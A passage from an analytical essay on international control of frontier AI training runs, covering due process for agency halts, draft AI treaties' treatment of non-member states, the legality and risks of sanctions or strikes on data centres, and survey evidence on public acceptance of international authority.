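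2. The director-general orders a seven-day stop without warning. The company saves its work so that it can resume where it left off.
3. Within 48 hours, the agency gives Arcadia and the company its reasons in writing, including what the company would have to show to restart the run.
4. Before the seven days are up, three reviewers from outside the agency hear both sides. If some of the evidence is too dangerous to show the company, a lawyer with security clearance examines it and argues on the company's behalf.
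5. If the reviewers find the evidence sufficient, they extend the halt to thirty days. It then lapses unless the agency's council renews it on the basis of a new test, for at most thirty days at a time.
6. Arcadia or the company can appeal to the tribunal, which must rule within sixty days of the first stop. Appealing does not lift the halt.
7. If the tribunal finds that the agency had too little evidence or broke the procedure, it ends the halt and awards compensation.

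The surprise halt follows the reasoning in the first *Kadi* judgment, and it harms the company far less than the freeze harmed Kadi. At 2 dollars an hour for each of 1,000 chips, seven idle days cost 336,000 dollars and sixty cost 2.88 million, although a lost lead over competitors could cost much more. The halt has to continue during an appeal because the run needs only nine more days, and the company could otherwise finish the model well before the tribunal ruled.

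Since nobody can reliably identify false halts afterwards, compensation should depend on what the agency knew at the time. The money should come from a separate fund that all members pay into. If the agency had to pay for false halts from its own budget but not for disasters, its officials would have a reason to let doubtful runs continue.

### What the published treaty provides

The book-site treaty covers some of these steps better than others.

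| Step | Article | What it provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | IV, X | Access to code, data and saved models, and inspections on "credible information" | A standard of proof for pausing a run |
| Provisional stop | IV | A pause if monitoring shows worrying abilities or behaviour | A time limit |
| Reasons | XII | A public statement when a state sabotages or attacks AI hardware | Reasons for a pause |
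| Secret material | X, XIII | A duty to protect secrets, with disclosure if the director-general thinks it may be needed to prevent extinction | An independent reviewer |
| Renewal | III | A thirty-day expiry for emergency changes to the limits | Any expiry for a pause |
| Appeal | IV, XI | Appeals against slow approvals, and a council that considers disputes | A court, and an appeal against a pause |
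| Compensation | None | Nothing | Payment for a wrongful halt |

Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a government that bombs Arcadia's data centre must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, but the agency need not publish anything when it pauses Arcadia's run. Arcadia could appeal if the agency took too long to approve the run, but not if the agency approved it and then paused it indefinitely. Arcadia also could not appeal if the agency switched off chips under Article VII because it could not verify their use.

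The dispute procedure in Article XI does not solve this problem. Only states can use it, so the company could not, and it mainly covers violations by other states. Disputes also go to the council that oversees the agency's staff, so the council would be judging its own side.

The treaty is an illustrative draft by people who say they are not well versed in international law, and it leaves many details to annexes that have not been written. The lack of a time limit, written reasons and a court may therefore be unintended. A time limit and written reasons would be easy to add. A court would be a larger change, because its judges could overrule the council.

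### Evidence that nobody may see

Some of the evidence for a halt would be dangerous to publish. Test results might reveal how to misuse the model, the model is a trade secret, and the first tip may have come from a spy. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that verification could leak sensitive information.

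The final *Kadi* judgment required the EU to ask the UN committee, and through it the government that proposed the listing, for any information or evidence, "confidential or not", needed to check the reasons for the listing. *Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi Press Release 18 July 2013* (2013), from Kadi's lawyers, Carter-Ruck, reproduces the passage. The government can still refuse, but the court will then decide without its evidence and may annul the listing.

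Applied to AI, that rule could end the halt on a dangerous model because a government refused to expose a spy. The agency could avoid most of this problem by using secret intelligence only to decide where to look. Once inspectors had access to the model, the agency could base the halt on their tests. The reviewers could repeat those tests in the company's building without taking a copy of the model.

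A lawyer with security clearance is only a partial substitute for open evidence. Britain has used such lawyers since the 1990s, but they generally cannot discuss the secret material with the client once they have seen it. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that terrorism suspects in detention must know enough about the allegations to give their lawyers effective instructions. Arcadia's company would similarly need to know that its model had broken into a network, though not necessarily how.

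### Inspectors who need the company's help

The inspectors would depend on the company's engineers to explain the code, and perhaps on the company for their next job. Few people have the relevant experience. The book-site treaty cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous computing budget to develop a leading model. The skills needed to inspect a model are less rare than those needed to build one, but many good inspectors would still come from the industry and expect to return to it.

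A regulator can rely too much on the companies it oversees. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. To reduce this risk, an AI agency could rotate its inspectors between companies and bar them from working for a company they had inspected for, say, two years. It could also repeat part of a company's computation on its own machines, which *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* allows.

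The treaty would free the agency from dependence on company fees by funding it from governments' contributions. But those contributions would roughly follow the UN's scale, on which the United States and China together pay about 42 per cent, so either could threaten to withhold its share after an unwelcome inspection. Members could limit that threat by paying several years in advance.

### Emergencies that do not end

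The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also admits that its agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though it thinks the present course is riskier. Emergency powers are the most obvious pathway. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. By the time it ended two years later, a new law had made versions of several of the powers permanent.

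The thirty-day limit in Article III of the book-site treaty does not forbid the director-general from issuing the same emergency change again on day 31. The limit is also easy to extend, because ten of the council's fifteen members make a quorum and a majority of those present and voting is enough. Six members could therefore keep a lower threshold in force for the whole world. The treaty should forbid repeat orders on the same evidence and require a majority of all fifteen members for an extension.

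In 2004 the American law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed that each extension of a state of emergency should need a larger majority, rising from 60 to 70 and then 80 per cent. On a council of fifteen, that means nine votes, then eleven, then twelve. This rule would suit emergency powers over a whole industry, such as a sudden cut in the compute threshold, because a small minority could eventually end them. It would work much less well for a halt on a single model such as Arcadia's, because four members could end the halt after a few months even if the model was as dangerous as before. For a single model, it is better to require a new test at each renewal.

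## May an AI agency bind states that never joined?

Suppose Arcadia never joins the treaty. The United States, China and most other countries have stopped training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but Arcadia's company starts its run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, the treaty does not bind Arcadia. But if one such run could cause a worldwide disaster, the members are still in danger even though they gave up their own runs.

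*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* roughly estimates that if the United States alone stopped advancing its AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it estimates that the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes other ways a country outside the treaty could weaken a halt. Researchers could move to that country, and a member could secretly send its forbidden research there. Companies would lobby their governments not to join, because they would lose business to foreign rivals with fewer rules to follow. MIRI also admits that a partial treaty slows the careful countries while the reckless ones carry on.

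### The argument from imposed risk

The main moral argument for stopping Arcadia is that sovereignty does not include a right to endanger other people. Arcadia's claim to decide alone comes from its people's right to run their own affairs. A risk to everyone else is not only their affair, so Arcadia cannot defend itself by saying that it never signed.

Suppose a country has 4 per cent of the world's people, roughly the American share, and allows a run with a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

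0.0001 × 8.2 billion = 820,000

About 33,000 of those expected deaths are at home and 787,000 abroad. Foreigners bear 96 per cent of the expected harm at any probability, as long as the harm would fall evenly on humanity.

This also distorts the government's incentives. If all the benefits stay at home and the government counts only its own citizens, it will approve the run whenever the benefits exceed 4 per cent of the expected harm. It could therefore approve a run whose expected harm is up to 25 times its benefits.

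The government's incentives are better if the benefits cross borders too. If the model might find a cancer cure that everyone could use, 96 per cent of that benefit would also go to foreigners, and the government's calculation would give the same result as one made for the whole world. But foreigners could still object that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take the risk.

### The smelter at Trail

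The best-known legal version of this argument comes from a dispute over a Canadian smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia valley into Washington state. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) reproduces the 1935 convention in which Canada agreed to pay 350,000 dollars for damage before 1932. The two governments also set up a tribunal with an American, a Canadian and a Belgian member to decide about later damage and how the smelter should operate in future.

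The tribunal toured the valley, inspected the plant and heard witnesses for months, then asked for more time because it considered its data inadequate. In 1941 it held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, so that fumes cause injury in another state. It limited this rule to cases with serious consequences and "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. It set limits on the smelter's emissions and ordered it to stop causing damage, but did not close it.

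The award supports the moral argument but gives less support to an AI agency. The judges' authority came from Canada's consent to the tribunal, and Arcadia has accepted no tribunal. The fumes had also done damage that experts could measure, whereas Arcadia's unfinished model has hurt nobody.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, later extended the principle from damage to risk. Its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) cover lawful activities that could do significant physical harm across a border. According to the preamble, a state's freedom to allow activities on its territory "is not unlimited". Under Article 2, the relevant risks include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Arcadia therefore could not dismiss its neighbours' fears merely because a disaster was unlikely.

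The articles are not a treaty, and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty that states had based on them. But in 1996 the International Court of Justice recognised a general duty to prevent environmental harm across borders, which binds even states that have signed nothing about AI. It is uncertain how far this duty covers training runs. A model could do physical harm by disabling a foreign power station, but putting foreign workers out of a job would not be physical harm.

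The remedies are modest too. A country at risk can demand precautions and help design them, but the International Law Commission denies it a veto over the project. If Arcadia took no precautions, it could be legally responsible for that failure, but the failure would not make the run itself illegal.

So Arcadia probably has a duty to take care not to harm other countries, and perhaps to consult them, but not to obey an agency it never joined. The moral argument is similarly limited. Outsiders may have a right to stop Arcadia without having authority over it, just as a passenger may grab the wheel from a drunk driver. A halt order could still matter as a warning, because Arcadia could not later claim that it didn't know about the danger.

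### How likely must the harm be?

Every country exposes its neighbours to some risk, for instance from aircraft and nuclear power stations, so the argument needs a minimum probability of harm. Expected deaths do not provide one. A one in a billion chance of killing everybody means about eight expected deaths, but nobody would invade a country to prevent that.

The evidence about AI is also much weaker than the evidence about the smelter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. That result is worrying, but it concerns AI in general, not Arcadia's run. The run would use less than a third of the computation behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model anyone can already download.

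The institute could reply that better training methods will make runs of this size more dangerous each year, and that nobody knows which run will be the first to be too dangerous. That is a good reason to have a general limit, but only weak evidence that this run is dangerous enough to justify attacking a country that never accepted the limit. A test in which the model broke into a foreign network would be much better evidence, but inspectors could probably run one only if Arcadia let them in. Outsiders could reasonably treat a refusal to allow any independent test as grounds for restricting trade, though not as proof of danger.

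### Would the argument apply to coal and viruses?

If cross-border harm were enough to justify coercion, Bangladesh, which is threatened by rising seas, would have a stronger claim to shut foreign coal plants than anyone has to shut Arcadia's data centre. Scientists understand the harm from burning coal much better than the danger from Arcadia's model.

A defender can answer that coal, like the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, does gradual harm and leaves time to negotiate, while one training run might cause a catastrophe. This difference is convincing, but laboratories that make dangerous viruses more contagious pose the same kind of sudden risk, because a single leak could start a pandemic. A government that demands access to Arcadia's data centre should therefore be prepared to admit inspectors to its own virus laboratories.

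### Who may act when experts disagree?

Suppose twenty governments each assess a harmless run, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it must attack. If their mistakes are independent and any one of them may act, the probability of at least one attack is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When anyone may act alone, whoever makes the most extreme estimate decides. If at least five of the twenty governments had to agree, the probability of attacking the harmless run would drop to about 0.3 per cent.

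The improvement would be smaller in practice, because governments share intelligence and may all make the same mistake. Requiring agreement also makes it harder to stop a dangerous run. But a group of governments with separate experts would still be a safer judge than whichever government is most frightened.

Arcadia's people should have some say as well. They are exposed to the models that member states already have and to any runs that the agency approves. If bearing a risk gives Americans a claim over Arcadia's decisions, Arcadians have the same claim over American ones. The agency could give outsiders a say without a vote by giving them notice, showing them its evidence and letting them challenge a decision before its tribunal. Members might reply that Arcadia could get a say by joining, but the institute's draft wouldn't give ordinary members a vote either.

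### Refusing chips, and then trade

The mildest way to stop an outsider is to refuse to sell it what it needs. A few companies control most of the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that etch the smallest circuits, and three firms dominate the special memory the chips use. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The members would also block outsiders from using their chips over the internet.

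Refusing to sell chips does not intrude on Arcadia's territory, so it is much easier to justify than force. World Trade Organization rules generally prohibit export bans but make an exception for national security, though governments dispute its limits. But like Belfield's chip agreement, a refusal to sell would come too late to stop Arcadia's current run. It would mainly keep the company from building a larger cluster later.

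The ban in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* also covers more than AI chips. Article VI sets a presumption against selling AI chips to outsiders, and it forbids selling them other advanced chips without the agency's permission. The treaty defines an advanced chip as one made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which chipmakers introduced around 2011. On a literal reading, Arcadia might need the agency's permission to import ordinary phones and laptops. A government that joined under that pressure would hardly be consenting freely.

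Sanctions go further by freezing assets or cutting off trade in unrelated goods. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not break the customary rule against intervening in another country's affairs. But if sanctions violate a trade agreement or other promise to Arcadia, the states imposing them normally need to show that Arcadia broke the law first. Arcadia would not break the law by crossing a limit it never accepted, but it might by refusing to take any precautions against serious harm abroad. The members therefore have a reason to rely on the duty of prevention rather than on their own treaty.

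In a June 2026 article for the online magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, proposed export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services against states that don't join. He did not mention force. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how to treat a country outside the rules. The example is discouraging because North Korea kept its nuclear weapons, as MIRI's own draft acknowledges.

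### A Security Council decision

The Security Council could use its Chapter VII powers to order Arcadia to stop. Arcadia would have a legal duty to obey even though it had rejected the AI treaty, because it accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN. The Council could also set a compute limit for all states, just as it set rules for all of them on terrorists' access to weapons in Resolution 1540.

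This is the best legal basis for binding an outsider, but the American and Chinese vetoes make it unfair. The unfairness would be less serious if both countries had already accepted the same limit and let inspectors check their compliance. The Council would then be asking Arcadia to follow a rule that the United States and China already followed. Either country could still block enforcement against itself if it later cheated.

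### Is a training run an armed attack?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force between states, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, applies this right to "imminent" attacks as well as actual ones. But *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 paper on computer warfare, reported that scholars disagree about whether Article 51 includes a right to strike first.

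Those who accept a right to strike first often cite the *Caroline* case of 1837, in which British forces crossed into New York and destroyed a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that such an act required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Arcadia's run would not meet that test, since other countries would have weeks to consider what to do.

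A looser view is that an attack is imminent when the victim has its last good chance to prevent it. This view suits AI better, because a finished model can fit on a hard drive, and bombing a data centre would not destroy copies stored elsewhere. The last good chance might therefore come before training ends. But governments could easily abuse this view, because they can almost always say that waiting would be more dangerous. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to forestall a threat from weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

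In *Embodied artificial intelligence and jus ad bellum necessity*, Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard go further. They would change the law to let a state act against a threat that is hidden and not yet imminent, a conclusion they call "undeniably controversial". But even their rule covers only the threat of a grave use of force. Arcadia's company wants to sell a model, and nobody in Arcadia plans to attack anyone. If the model escaped and killed people abroad, most lawyers would not call the accident an armed attack by Arcadia.

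This is a bigger obstacle than the dispute over timing. There is a reasonable moral case for extending the law of self-defence to accidents that might kill everybody, but states would have to agree to the change. Otherwise, any government that feared a neighbour's nuclear plant or virus laboratory could claim the same right.

### The danger of a strike

An attack on a data centre could start a war even if the attacker wanted only to destroy chips. In 2026 Iran struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and contributors to the legal website Just Security concluded that its bombardment of the two countries had undeniably begun an international armed conflict with both. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) warns that such strikes risk being indiscriminate, since civilians depend on the same computers for everyday services.

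Arcadia's company could reduce that danger by keeping its AI chips away from other computers. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members would have to try to do this, but outsiders would not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recommends building data centres far from cities for a similar reason. They expect rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects, and they want better cyberattacks so that governments can avoid bombing.

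Before attacking, a government should compare the danger it removes with the danger it adds. Let *p* be the probability that the run causes a catastrophe, *s* the share of that danger that the strike removes, and *q* the probability that the strike starts an equally terrible war. The strike lowers the total risk only if

*s* × *p* > *q*

If the run has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the strike removes only half of that danger because the company may have hidden copies, the chance of a terrible war must be below 0.5 per cent. A strike on Arcadia might meet that condition if Arcadia had no powerful allies, but a strike on the United States or China very probably would not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but it gives reasons to doubt that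 this would happen over AI, including that both leading AI countries have nuclear weapons.

| Route | Legal position towards an outsider | Effect on Arcadia's 35-day run | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing chips | Mostly lawful, subject to trade agreements | None, though it prevents larger runs later | Low |
| Sanctions | Lawful if they break no duty owed to Arcadia, or if they answer an earlier wrong | Works only if the government gives way quickly | Moderate |
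| Security Council order | Binding on every UN member, but open to a veto | A legal duty to stop, which others may have to enforce | Depends on whether the Council authorises force |
| Force without the Council | Unlawful on the usual view, because there is no armed attack | Could destroy the chips but not hidden copies | High |

### What the drafts say about outsiders

The two draft treaties use almost the same words about states that stay out. Article I allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and gives the reason as "the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Members must also assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence in non-member states. Article X encourages members to help detect dangerous AI work in those states, but does not require it.

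Article XII allows members to take protective actions, which can include military strikes, against non-members as well as members. The drafts base these actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. A member should normally try milder steps first, such as visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It may not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for changing the target's government. Under Article XV, a state must give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving, and it remains exposed to protective action afterwards.

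*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defends stating the threat of force openly. Similar treaties often leave it implicit, but the paper argues that a clear warning deters violations better and allows the treaty to set limits on force. It also argues that no treaty can stop a government from defending itself when it believes its survival is at stake. On that view, a treaty that didn't mention force would leave governments to use it without any rules.

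Yudkowsky and Soares make the moral case more bluntly in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website. They expect few countries to refuse, because a government that understood the danger would not want to kill its own people. If a country pressed ahead anyway, they think saving humanity would justify limited military action, or even war if that country escalated. Their argument is persuasive if they are right about the danger. But by their own account, most of the countries that refused would be ones that disagreed about the danger, so members would be using force to settle a scientific dispute.

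### Can members license an attack on a non-member?

A state that joins the treaty arguably accepts in advance that others may act against it, but Arcadia has not accepted this. Under Article XII, members promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression, and that promise binds only them. Arcadia would keep its right of self-defence against the attackers. The UN Charter also prevails over other treaties, so a group of countries cannot create an exception to its ban on force by agreement among themselves.

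The institute's draft cites the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that governments sometimes use force or sabotage against weapons programmes, but they do not establish a right to do so. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes the American attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 as part of a deliberate pattern of treating the ban on force as optional.

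Iran and Iraq had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan never did, and no foreign government bombed their programmes to stop them from getting nuclear weapons. The drafts' answer is that the world has survived a few extra nuclear powers but could not survive one superintelligence. The institute does have one example of coercion against a state outside the treaty, the 2006 sanctions on North Korea. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, so the example supports going to the Council rather than acting alone.

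The standard of proof is another weakness. The Trail tribunal required clear and convincing evidence before it would hold Canada responsible for fumes, while the drafts require only "credible evidence" before a member bombs a data centre. Members can agree to presume that an unauthorised run over the limit is aimed at superintelligence, but using that presumption against a country that never agreed to it is much harder to justify.

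States that never joined also have nowhere to complain, because only members can use the dispute procedure in Article XI, even for complaints about the misuse of protective action. The council must review each action, but under the institute's draft it could not condemn an American strike on Arcadia without American agreement. The book-site treaty is better on this point because its council decides by majority and reports to all members.

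A fairer treaty would give an outsider the same hearing as a member and offer it an inspection before any sanctions. It would also require Security Council approval for force, although a single permanent member could then use its veto to protect a dangerous project. The treaty's members could instead require a large majority of their own council. This would reduce the risk that one government's mistake leads to an attack, but the attack would still be illegal under the usual reading of the UN Charter.

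Even these changes would do little if the outsider were the United States. It could veto any order from the Council, its companies design most of the world's AI chips, and attacking its data centres would risk nuclear war. The other countries would have to offer it terms it would accept.

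## What makes people accept an international authority?

Even if Arcadia won every safeguard it wanted in a treaty, its people could still believe that a foreign agency has no right to stop their company. That belief would matter because the agency would have no police. It would depend on Arcadian officials to enforce a halt and on the company's engineers to obey it, and both are more likely to cooperate if they think the agency has a right to give the order.

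Scholte (2019), in *Sources of Legitimacy in Global Governance*, describes perceived legitimacy as an underlying confidence in an authority, which lets people accept decisions they oppose. His example is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. Most observers think it handled several global crises poorly, yet influential elites have generally continued to support it.

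Even universal belief would not prove that the agency had a right to rule. Scholte points to the Nuremberg rallies of the 1930s, whose crowds fervently embraced the Nazi regime. People can also wrongly reject an agency that is doing its job well, for instance if Arcadia's company spread lies about it. But belief has some bearing on the moral question. Raz, Buchanan and Keohane all think an authority has to justify itself at least partly by its results, and an agency that nobody obeys will achieve little.

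### Half a point of confidence

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) tested what raises people's confidence in such bodies. In late 2016 the researchers surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany (1,586), the United States (1,393), South Africa (1,384) and the Philippines (1,358). Most respondents read a short favourable statement about an organisation, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A randomly chosen control group gave a rating without reading anything. The researchers did this separately for the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the IMF.

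| What the statement was about | Average rise in confidence (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| An equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant, so chance alone would rarely produce them. They are modest, but each came from reading one short statement. Dellmuth and colleagues compared each group with the control group, so the ranking of the six effects is less certain than the finding that all of them matter. People seem to care about both how a body decides and what it achieves, so good results alone may not win them over.

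The respondents read only good news, and never that their country had no say. People usually react more strongly to bad news than to good, so having no say might matter more than the small effect of an equal say suggests. The result is therefore only limited encouragement for supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which gives most countries no vote.

The results also varied between organisations. Five of the six statements raised confidence in the IMF, only the two about democracy did so for the UN's work on conflict, and none had a significant effect for its work on climate. One explanation that Dellmuth and colleagues consider is that people hold more powerful bodies to more demanding standards. The IMF has a great deal of authority and the UN's climate body has very little. Another is that respondents already had firm opinions about climate talks, because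 governments had signed the Paris Agreement less than a year earlier. Three cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. If the first is right, an agency that could stop a country's most valuable AI project would face an especially demanding public.

### Do people mind losing national control?

Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017) studied the loss of control directly, by varying how much power a global climate institution would have in a survey of about 1,600 people in each of Germany and the United States. On average, neither a move towards majority voting between states nor the automatic application of international decisions at home significantly changed how legitimate people thought the institution was. Respondents understood that their country would lose control over climate policy, but their judgements depended more on how good they thought the institution's procedures and results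 were, and on their interest in international politics.

An average effect near zero could hide some people who welcomed the change and others who hated it, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2022) surveyed Germans and Americans in May 2019 using a conjoint experiment, in which people compare made-up organisations whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. Their chapter *Communication about authority and purpose* concludes that information about an organisation's procedures and performance has larger effects than information about its authority and purpose.

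People may even prefer a body with more power. In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera asked people to choose between versions of the UN that differed in nine ways. As they describe in Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, they surveyed 7,610 people online in 2019 in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. On average, respondents favoured binding decisions on important economic and environmental matters as well as on security. They also favoured a second chamber with directly elected members.

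The least popular option in all six countries was to make decisions binding only on states that voluntarily accept them. This is a problem for the view that authority over states must rest on their consent, since ordinary people apparently don't want each government to choose which decisions to follow. But respondents may have been thinking mainly of other governments, and wanted those bound more tightly than their own. Democracy Without Borders' *International survey* (2022) found that people in China, Russia and the United States tended to want their own country to keep its Security Council veto, while people in the other three countries were much less keen on the existing vetoes.

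In all these experiments, people cared about how an organisation works, but extra authority repelled them in some, attracted them in others and made little difference in the rest. The experiments tested different organisations and powers, which may explain much of the variation. Whether a country would gain or lose influence probably matters too, since Ghassim and colleagues found that it affected which reforms people supported.

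### What Americans and Chinese think about controlling AI

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) describes a similar experiment on AI, carried out in December 2025 in seven countries, including the two that lead the field. People chose between paired proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and war. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, gave responsibility to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

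Across all seven countries, proposals that favoured safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that favoured innovation. International proposals were only about 3 points more likely to be chosen than national ones. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, although their government had proposed an international AI organisation five months earlier.

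An AI agency's international character would therefore have the least support in China and the United States, the two countries whose cooperation it needs most. Both were among the three countries where people most strongly agreed that AI needs regulation, so the lack of support isn't due to indifference about AI. Surveys in both countries have found that people trust their own government most on AI and the rival government least. This could cause trouble for a treaty that requires both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve each training run.

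Other pollsters have asked about parts of the question. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked a survey panel at RAND, an American research organisation, whom they would trust with advanced AI. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, briefed Americans on the arguments for and against banning autonomous weapons before asking for their views. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* covers a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress about a bill before Congress. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April poll by his firm, Change Research. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* covers a September 2026 poll that Public First carried out for Politico in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain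 and the United States.

| Poll | Sample | What people considered | Result | Was their own country to be bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 people, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States | National or international regulation of AI | International preferred in five countries, national in China, no clear preference in the United States | Not spelled out |
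| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 American adults | "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" came first, ahead of multinational and public-private partnerships | Not mentioned |
| CISSM | Americans who had read a briefing | A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it | 74% in favour | Implied, because the United States would help create the treaty |
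| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | More than 1,300 likely American voters | A pause in advanced AI until a federal regulator sets rules, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% in favour, 25% against | Yes, by an American law |
| Change Research, in Swartz | 2,702 registered American voters | Stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority in favour | Yes, by American rules |
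| Public First, in Digi24 | More than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries | Pausing AI development to reduce risks, or continuing it for "significant benefits" | 45–51% for a pause, 30–40% for continuing | No law or treaty mentioned |

None of these pollsters asked people whether their government should obey an international order to stop a training run in their own country. The question about autonomous weapons comes closest, because it included both a treaty and an agency. Republicans and Democrats supported the proposal almost equally, although overall support had fallen from 81 per cent in 2024. But a weapon that chooses its own targets is easier to condemn than a training run that might produce a useful medical model.

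The RAND answers are harder to interpret. The question was about who should run advanced AI, not who should be able to stop it. "None of the above" was the most popular single answer, so many people may not have formed an opinion yet. Those who thought monitoring was important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, which is some encouragement for supporters of an agency. But 72 per cent of the sample also rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10.

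Poll results also depend heavily on wording. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight ways of asking. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it, in the same month that 68 per cent of likely voters backed the bill for a pause. Quoting a single figure for public support for a halt probably overstates how settled people's opinions are.

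### Elites, and leaders who attack the agency

Officials who negotiate a treaty might overestimate how willing the public is to accept it. Leaders in politics, business and the media tend to have more confidence in bodies such as the UN than the public does. Scholte describes a significant gap between sceptical citizens and elites who favour globalisation, though he warns against exaggerating popular opposition.

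On AI, better-off people seem to differ from everyone else mainly on matters other than international authority. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who had high incomes, a high level of education and managerial or professional jobs with all other respondents. The better-off group gave safety less priority over innovation and had a stronger preference for government over company control, but the two groups did not differ significantly on national versus international regulation. This is weak evidence about the people who would negotiate the treaty, because ministers and heads of AI companies may hold different views from well-paid managers and professionals who answer an online survey.

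Governments can also turn the public against an organisation, as populist leaders have tried to do with international courts. Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg tested the effect of such messages in experiments published in 2021, which covered five organisations and involved almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society groups changed people's opinions more than messages from the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. An agency that halted an American run would therefore be at a disadvantage if the president attacked the decision, even if its own explanation was better. Its defenders would benefit from having respected Americans explain the evidence.

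### When an order has a price

People lose nothing by telling a pollster that they support an agency. If the agency stopped Arcadia's run, the company's engineers might lose their jobs and its investors their money, and they would know whom to blame. The people the halt protected might never learn that they had been in danger. Suppose 74 per cent of Arcadians supported the agency when Arcadia joined the treaty, and a third of those supporters changed their minds after the first costly halt. Support would fall to 49 per cent.

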